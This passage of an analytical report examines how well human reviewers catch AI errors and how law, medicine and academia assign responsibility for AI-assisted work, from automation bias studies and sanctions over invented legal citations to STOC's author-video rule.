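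The experiment probably doesn't measure how often radiologists miss errors in a hospital. No patient's health depended on the answers, and about a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Such frequent errors might have made the radiologists more suspicious than usual. Errors are rarer in practice, and people who rarely see errors may stop looking for them.

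Training doesn't seem to stop people from accepting a machine's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each worked through six written cases with advice from a chatbot. Doctors who received sound advice throughout averaged 84.9%, while those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases averaged 73.3%. The study was small and the patients were fictional, but the doctors still followed some of the chatbot's bad advice despite their recent training.

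### Colonoscopy after doctors get used to AI

Reviewers may also become worse at doing the work themselves. Doctors performing a colonoscopy look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can highlight possible ones on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. It looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

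Before AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it arrived, doctors working without it found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). If the patients were comparable, the doctors were missing adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 than before. All 19 doctors were experienced, with over 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The drop is worrying, but the study doesn't prove that AI caused it. The study didn't assign patients to the two periods at random, and the doctors may have used AI more for some kinds of patient than others. The centres also became busier, so fatigue may have contributed. Examinations with AI in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, also below the original rate. Randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection, so something other than lost skill may have changed at these centres. Three months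 is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. A trial that repeatedly tested the same doctors without AI would show much more clearly whether AI caused the drop.

### When people and machines do better together

The best evidence that people and machines can work well together comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every scan. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard screening or to a system in which AI first scored each scan for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's marks to guide them. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI, and false alarms barely increased.

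Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A follow-up by Gommers and colleagues (2026) partly addresses this concern. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which the screening may have missed, were slightly less common in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76.

MASAI shows that AI can improve the work of radiologists. No group of women in the trial had their scans read by AI alone, so it can't show how much radiologists improve on what AI would do without them. Laws that require human review need evidence of what the reviewer adds.

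*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Human review may therefore add least when the machine is already more accurate than its reviewer, a situation legislators increasingly face. But the experiments used many different tasks and mostly older systems, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

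### What checking 10,000 files achieves

If an insurer uses AI to process 10,000 claims and the AI gets 2% of them wrong, it makes 200 errors. If staff read every file and catch 30% of the errors, which is within the range of the mammography results, they correct 60 and miss 140, so the error rate falls from 2% to 1.4%.

The cost depends mostly on how long the staff spend on each file. The table is based on an assumed wage of $35 an hour, which is what William Henig earned reviewing documents at Quinn Emanuel. The first row uses his pace of 83 seconds a document, and the last uses a time close to that in GDPval, where an expert took over an hour to make a comparison.

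| Time per file | Total hours | Total cost | Cost per error caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 83 seconds | 231 | $8,069 | $134 |
| 10 minutes | 1,667 | $58,333 | $972 |
| 1 hour | 10,000 | $350,000 | $5,833 |

People who spend an hour on a file should catch more than 30% of the errors, but even if they caught all 200, each error caught would cost $1,750. Whether that is worth paying depends on whether a typical error denies somebody an operation or misstates a postcode.

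The calculation so far assumes that the staff never spoil a correct file. Let N be the number of files, e the AI's error rate, c the share of errors that reviewers catch, and f the share of correct files that they wrongly change. The number of wrong files after review is

N × [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f].

If reviewers wrongly change just 1% of the correct files, they create 98 new errors while fixing 60, and 238 files end up wrong, compared with 200 if the insurer had skipped the review. With these figures, review helps only if reviewers wrongly change less than about 0.6% of the correct files.

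A better AI makes checking less worthwhile. If it gets only 0.2% of files wrong, or one in 500, the same staff at Henig's pace catch six errors for the same $8,069, or about $1,345 each. The staff also find it harder to stay alert when errors are this rare.

Checking fewer files more carefully would usually work better. Suppose the insurer can identify 1,000 risky files that contain half of the 200 errors. For the same money, staff could spend ten times as long on each. If they then caught 70% of the errors in those files, they would fix 70, compared with 60 from skimming everything. The Swedish radiologists did something similar when they gave high-risk scans a second reading.

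### Who takes the blame for an invented case

The legal profession holds lawyers responsible for checking the AI output they use. In July 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers don't have to become experts in the technology, but they must understand a tool's limits and verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. They can't rely on a tool alone for work that calls for professional judgment. Managers must set clear policies and supervise the people who use AI, and lawyers need a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from it.

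Sensibly, the opinion doesn't always require a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts to reread the entire set. A lawyer who bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes instructing an AI may charge for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours saved. At least under hourly billing, then, lawyers have no financial reason to skip the review. Alabama's state bar gave a similar warning against inflated bills in July 2026, according to Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing*.

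The ABA's opinion is only advice, but judges can punish lawyers directly. In US federal courts, whoever signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law and facts behind it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research and cited several cases it had invented. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without checking them. The judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them.

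Later penalties have sometimes been harsher. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines weren't working as a deterrent. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, although only one of them had used ChatGPT.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a worldwide database of decisions in which courts dealt with material that AI had invented. It passed 700 cases by the end of 2025, when he was adding several a day. At that rate the total would be well over 1,000 by December 2026. Many of the cases involve people representing themselves, and some ended with only a warning, so the total doesn't measure how many lawyers were punished.

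One federal judge has gone beyond punishing false citations and barred lawyers from using AI while they address her court. Davis (2026), in *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*, reports that at a November hearing in an Illinois employment case, lawyer Tom Applewhite consulted AI on his phone to answer nearly all of Judge Nancy Rosenstengel's questions. She found that he had "offloaded core legal tasks to AI" without taking time to verify the results, but she didn't punish him. Applewhite says he used AI responsibly.

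The ban applies even if every answer is correct, but it makes sense as a rule about checking. A lawyer who drafts with AI the night before can look up each case, while one who reads from a phone during a hearing can do little more than repeat what it shows.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when something goes wrong with an automated system, the nearest person working with it can take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the system and its designers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

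One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts blamed the operators, who had trusted the light.

Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had switched itself off. The crew suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised because the autopilot normally did it. They made serious mistakes, but the airline and the industry had made those mistakes likely. If the Polish colonoscopy results reflect a real loss of skill, a doctor could be in a similar position when the AI fails.

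One reply to Elish is that blame gives people a reason to check. If nobody were responsible for a filing, lawyers would have even less reason to look up the cases in it. The client and the court also know from the signature whom to ask. This argument works well for citations. A lawyer can look up a case in a minute or two and has full control over whether to file, so Schwartz and LoDuca were not in a moral crumple zone.

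Even in court, the threat of a penalty doesn't always make people check their citations, and invented ones kept appearing after the well-publicised penalty in *Mata*. But many more people were using AI by then, and some of them weren't lawyers and had no licence to lose, so the growing number of cases doesn't prove that penalties have no effect on lawyers.

The case for punishing reviewers who miss errors is much weaker when they can't realistically find them. A nurse who receives an unexplained sepsis score can't check it the way a lawyer can look up a cited case, and the threat of punishment doesn't change that. The threat may teach the nurse to follow the machine every time, because ignoring a correct alarm is easier to criticise than obeying a false one. Employers also often decide how long a review can take. If a hospital gives a radiologist thirty seconds per scan, blaming the radiologist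 for a missed tumour does little to change the schedule that made the mistake likely.

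## What the tests share, where they differ and who answers for the work

Courts and regulators in all seven areas assess judgment indirectly, because nobody can watch a decision form in someone's mind. They look at something easier to observe, such as what software can do, who signed a form, or whether a doctor had the information needed to check a recommendation. The table compares the main rule in each area.

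| Area | Question | Kind of test | As AI improves | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document review (*Lola* remark) | Could a machine have done all of it? | Capability | Less work counts as law practice | The supervising law firm |
| Legal software (*Reynoso*) | Did an unlicensed supplier give personal legal help? | Status | More programs give such help | The supplier, unless a statute accepts its disclaimer |
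| Patent obviousness (*Graham*, *KSR*) | Would a skilled person with ordinary tools have found it obvious? | Close to capability | Fewer inventions qualify | The owner, who may lose the patent |
| Patent inventorship (*Thaler v. Vidal*, 2025 guidance) | Did a natural person conceive it? | Status and origin | Same rule, harder to verify | The named inventor, but only for the declaration |
| Copyright (*Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Copyright Office report) | Did a person control the expression? | Status and origin | Same rule, harder to verify, though finer control may help some users | Whoever copies or distributes an infringing work |
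| Medical software (section 520) | Could the clinician check the basis of the advice? | Review | Honest compliance gets harder | The clinician, if the software is exempt |
| Official decisions (*Pintarich*) | Did an official reach a conclusion? | Origin | More letters may have no decision behind them | Perhaps nobody, unless a statute names someone |

### What one better model would change

If a company released a cheap model next month that could read contracts and design molecules as well as most specialists, the *Lola* remark, taken literally, would remove contract review from law practice on the day of its release. The effect on patents would be slower, since only new applications would face a higher bar, and only after specialists had adopted the model.

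The rules requiring inventors and authors to be human would stay the same but become harder to enforce. Twenty years ago, a good new molecule was fairly strong evidence that a chemist had thought of it, because few other things could have produced it. Once a machine can produce the same molecule, the patent office has to rely on the inventor's word or on records the inventor chose to keep. More people will then have inventions they did not conceive and could falsely claim that they did.

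Academic research has the same problem. Feige (2026) writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that AI is more and more often doing almost all of the work behind papers about as good as those at major theoretical computer science conferences. A good paper is therefore weaker evidence now that its author can do research.

### One drug project under all seven rules

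Suppose a small American drug company asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks a protein involved in gout. The AI designs one, drafts the patent application and makes a picture of the molecule for the company's website. It also writes a legal opinion concluding that the drug won't infringe anyone else's patents. Once the drug is on sale, a program built on the same AI suggests a dose for each patient. The company's Australian branch then receives a computer-generated letter from the tax office cancelling some interest the branch owes.

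A suitable specialist, such as a chemist, a lawyer or an official, handles each piece of work. The table compares specialists who shaped the result with those who only approved it.

| Work | Specialist shaped it | Specialist only approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule: inventorship | The chemist is the inventor if she supplied the structure | Probably no inventor |
| Molecule: obviousness | Arguable | Same |
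| Patent application | The patent attorney's signature is valid | Valid in form, but the attorney has certified an inquiry that never happened |
| Picture | Copyright in what the designer controlled | Probably no copyright |
| Legal opinion: *Lola* remark | Not law practice if a machine could do all of it | Same |
| Legal opinion: licensing | A licensed lawyer gave the advice | The lawyer still answers for advice she barely read |
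| Dose program | Exempt if the doctor could check its reasons | Same |
| Tax office letter | Decision | Doubtful |

The obviousness rule, the *Lola* remark and the medical exemption have the same result in both columns, so they don't reward the specialist who took more care. The rules for inventors, authors and Australian officials distinguish between the two specialists, but they depend on evidence that the specialists or their employers mostly control.

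The patent could fail because the molecule is obvious or because it has no inventor. Mukherjee and Chang, who discuss a similar molecule, add that even a team that gave an AI detailed specifications and repeated feedback might not have conceived the insight that made the invention work. Using a private AI could help the company show that the molecule isn't obvious, but not that it has an inventor.

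The legal opinion would be a harder case if the company had no lawyer and bought the opinion directly from a software supplier, because the *Lola* remark and *Reynoso* support opposite answers on whether the supplier would be practising law.

### Where responsibility goes

When a machine takes over part of a professional's work, sometimes no one is responsible for that part. In *Pintarich*, the tax office was not bound by its own letter because no official had decided what it said. Mukherjee and Chang call a similar problem in business the "enterprise responsibility gap". Employers are generally liable for what their employees do at work, but an AI system isn't an employee. If a company's hiring software gradually starts to discriminate, it may be impossible to tell whether the cause was the training data, the settings or something the software learned later. The company might then avoid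 liability while keeping the savings. American discrimination law narrows this gap, because it can hold employers liable for a tool's discriminatory effects even if another company built the tool.

In other cases, the professional remains responsible after losing most of their control. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. Mukherjee and Chang illustrate it with a Tesla driver who pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter after a fatal crash with Autopilot on. Utah's prescription pilot program could put doctors in a similar position, because an injured patient might sue the named doctor over a renewal the AI approved alone.

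Responsibility can also move to the company that built or deployed the system. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake, and Frankfort had to refund customers of its bankruptcy program. The company is often the best party to hold responsible, because it can see patterns that individual users can't. Suppose a dosing program makes one serious error per 1,000 patients, and 200 doctors each use it for 50 patients. It would make about ten errors, but each doctor would have only about a 5% chance of encountering one. A developer that collects reports from all the doctors could notice the errors and fix their cause.

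### Pasquale's rule of persons

Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, argues that law depends on reasons expressed in ordinary language by a responsible person. Computer code aims to remove ambiguity, but lawyers and officials often need flexible language for situations nobody foresaw. Automation doesn't remove human responsibility, because somebody wrote the code.

Pasquale's example of pure automation is a red-light camera that fines a motorist and takes the money from their bank account, with no appeal. This keeps officials' prejudice out of the individual fine, but it also means that no official has to explain it. He still thinks a chatbot is suitable for issuing fishing licences, and sees promise in an app that helps people in Maryland seal old criminal records. In general, he prefers software that assists lawyers to software that replaces them.

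His contrast between code and language is weaker now that language models can write flexible, readable reasons. He was writing about products like TurboTax and LegalZoom, which turn the law into fixed questions. He can still insist that a person take responsibility for the reasons a model writes, but that costs money. As he acknowledges, a machine looks better when people do the job badly, and many Americans face confusing forms and overworked officials. If only a lawyer may explain a tenant's rights, a tenant who can't afford one may get no explanation.

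Pasquale's rule is therefore more convincing for judges and officials than for those who only help someone understand the law. Judges and officials have power over other people, so a motorist needs to be able to challenge a fine. A tenant who gets advice from a chatbot can ignore it.

In *Rise of the Robot Lawyers?*, also published in 2019, Markovic predicted that machines would be unable to do higher-order legal work "for the foreseeable future". Language models have since done well on some of that work. But Markovic also argued that society's values would weigh against automating law on a large scale even if it were possible, and that argument doesn't weaken as machines improve.

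### Functional equivalence

Mukherjee and Chang's proposals for inventors and authors rest on a principle they call "functional equivalence". If the origin of a work remained unclear despite reasonable record-keeping, courts would treat human and machine contributions as equivalent when allocating rights and responsibility. This wouldn't give machines rights or imply that they are morally equal to people.

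Copyright law would presume that the person who directed the work was its author. To benefit, they would have to identify themselves, keep records such as prompts and edits, and certify that they had reviewed the final version. Clear evidence that the AI had worked without meaningful direction would defeat the presumption. Patent applicants would have to disclose the AI's part in the invention and explain how to reproduce the result.

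When an AI system injures someone, Mukherjee and Chang would look at who controlled its design and deployment. Developers of high-risk AI might be liable even if they weren't careless, and organisations that deploy AI would be liable more often than they are now. Careful testing and monitoring could reduce what they owe. For common but less serious harms, a fund could compensate people without requiring them to prove exactly what went wrong, as an American fund does for vaccine injuries.

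Mukherjee and Chang concede that, under their principle, AI might make culture more uniform and steer inventors toward whatever machines do easily. A further problem is that their rules can give the rights and the liability to different people. They reject a new kind of ownership right for AI output partly because it would break the link between rights and responsibility. Yet under their proposal, an amateur who directs an AI to design a medical implant could own the patent while the AI's developer bears much of the liability for a dangerous design. The proposal works better for the drug company because it both directs the AI and puts it to use.

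### Authorship as a position of accountability

*What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) describes authorship as a position of accountability. An author must be able to defend the work, respond to challenges, revise or retract it, and accept the consequences. Cao is partly responding to research suggesting that people who use AI get the blame when its output causes harm but share the credit when the output is good.

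Under Cao's standard, a person is an author only if their reasons shaped the work as it developed. Writing many prompts or choosing the final image isn't enough. The person's reasons can change in response to what the AI produces, but they must consciously accept or reject the changes, and the changes must affect what happens next. The person must also be able to take the work in a direction that the system didn't suggest. Someone who asks for a cat in boots and keeps regenerating the picture until they like one may never have done any of this.

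People can easily invent such reasons afterwards. A user who gets a beautiful picture by luck may claim it is exactly what they wanted. Cao replies that a genuine reason must have affected the work while it was in progress. If a user claims to have cared most about gloomy light but never rejected a sunny version, there is little reason to believe them.

This is a good answer, but applying it requires a detailed history of the work and somebody to examine it. Cao also admits that articulate people may explain choices they never controlled, while others who did control their choices struggle to describe them. Cao doesn't offer the framework as a legal test, and a busy copyright office would find it difficult to use. It would be much more useful to a publisher or an art school that can talk to the person and look through their drafts.

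### Pope Leo's warning about AI personhood

Speaking to AI scientists at the Vatican on 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV rejected the idea of making an AI system itself legally responsible. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*, he called machines "tools, not persons" and warned that giving them legal personhood risks "obscuring human responsibility" and leaving people who are harmed to confront "a faceless entity". AFPBB News' *ローマ教皇、AIに法的人格や権利を与えるべきではないと主張「機械は人間ではない」* (2026) reports that he wanted the humans who develop AI agents to be clearly responsible for what the agents do.

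Mukherjee and Chang cite a 2017 resolution in which the European Parliament suggested that the European Commission consider a special legal status for robots as "electronic persons".

The best argument against the Pope is that a company is a faceless legal person, yet Jake Moffatt successfully claimed money from one. Mukherjee and Chang note that the law treats companies as legal persons without treating them as human moral agents. The law could do the same for an AI system and require it to carry insurance. Someone injured by a robot might care more about being paid than about who is legally responsible.

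But a company usually has assets and people who run it. An AI system would have only the money its owner gave it, so the owner could keep the profits and leave the system with the debts. Air Canada tried something similar when it suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Compulsory insurance could pay the victims, but somebody would still need to stop the system from repeating the mistake. The Pope's warning is therefore persuasive, although developers aren't always the right people to hold responsible. If a developer designs a dosing program only for adults and a hospital uses it on children, the hospital is mostly at fault.

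### A conference that tests understanding

Theoretical computer scientists have begun to test whether authors understand their own papers. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, adopted experimental rules for its June 2027 meeting. *Explaining the New Policies* says that people can now use AI to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or the field. Such authors might be unable to answer basic questions about their work at the conference.

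Authors submitting to STOC may use AI but must disclose any substantive use. Under the call for papers, every listed author must be human and take full responsibility for the paper, and nobody may be an author on more than five submissions. Each paper needs a video, normally 20 to 30 minutes long, in which at least one author appears and explains the results, the main ideas behind the proofs and why the work matters. The *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare slides or edit the video, but not to generate the presentation.

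Huiberts (2026) recalls in *The STOC Video* that the conference had asked for videos since 2020, originally because of the pandemic. Using them to check understanding is new. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, which seems harsh if the theorem is correct and important.

The committee could watch every video once, but it would be a lot of work. STOC's public list contains 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in either of the two previous years. Their videos would last roughly 555 to 830 hours, or about six to eight hours per person if split among the 99 committee members.

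FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, relies more on disclosure. It prohibited AI-generated text in 2026, but Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* that authors may now use it if they disclose this and remain fully responsible for the work. The weakness of disclosure statements is that authors write them themselves. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) expects researchers to word these statements carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once universities use them to decide whom to hire. He quotes a proposal from a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's papers from July 2026 onward and test how well the candidate understands them, for example in a blackboard talk.

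### Would a test of understanding survive better AI?

STOC's test should last longer than a capability test because it doesn't depend on who discovered the result or whether a machine could have done so. Better AI may help more people pass, since it can explain a difficult proof as many times as a student needs. A student who spent a month learning an AI's proof could pass STOC's test, but learning an AI's invention the same way probably wouldn't make her its inventor under patent law.

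The recorded video is easier to get around. An AI can write the script and coach the speaker until the explanation sounds fluent, or produce a fake video of a real person. A reviewer also can't interrupt a recording with a question. Live questions at a blackboard, without a phone, would be a much better test but would take more of everyone's time. Fortnow suggests that an AI could interview job candidates about their research, though he suspects computer science departments would be uncomfortable with this. A well-prepared AI could expose bluffing better than a professor who hasn't read the paper.

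A harder problem is that AI can produce results that no human yet understands. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate solutions to many problems are hard to compute. Proof-checking software had certified that proof and some of the others, but a day after the release, apparently almost nobody understood any of the results. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years toward proving the conjecture, but she found the paper containing the proof so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. Probably nobody could have made an adequate STOC video about the proof that day.

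A proved theorem stays true while mathematicians learn why, but patients sometimes can't wait for an explanation. If a program chose better doses than any doctor, for reasons no doctor could follow, requiring doctors to be able to explain every dose would leave some patients worse off. A hospital could instead require doctors to know how well the program has worked for similar patients, when it tends to fail, and how to override it. Doctors could learn this, and examiners could test them on it, even if the program became much better than doctors at choosing doses.
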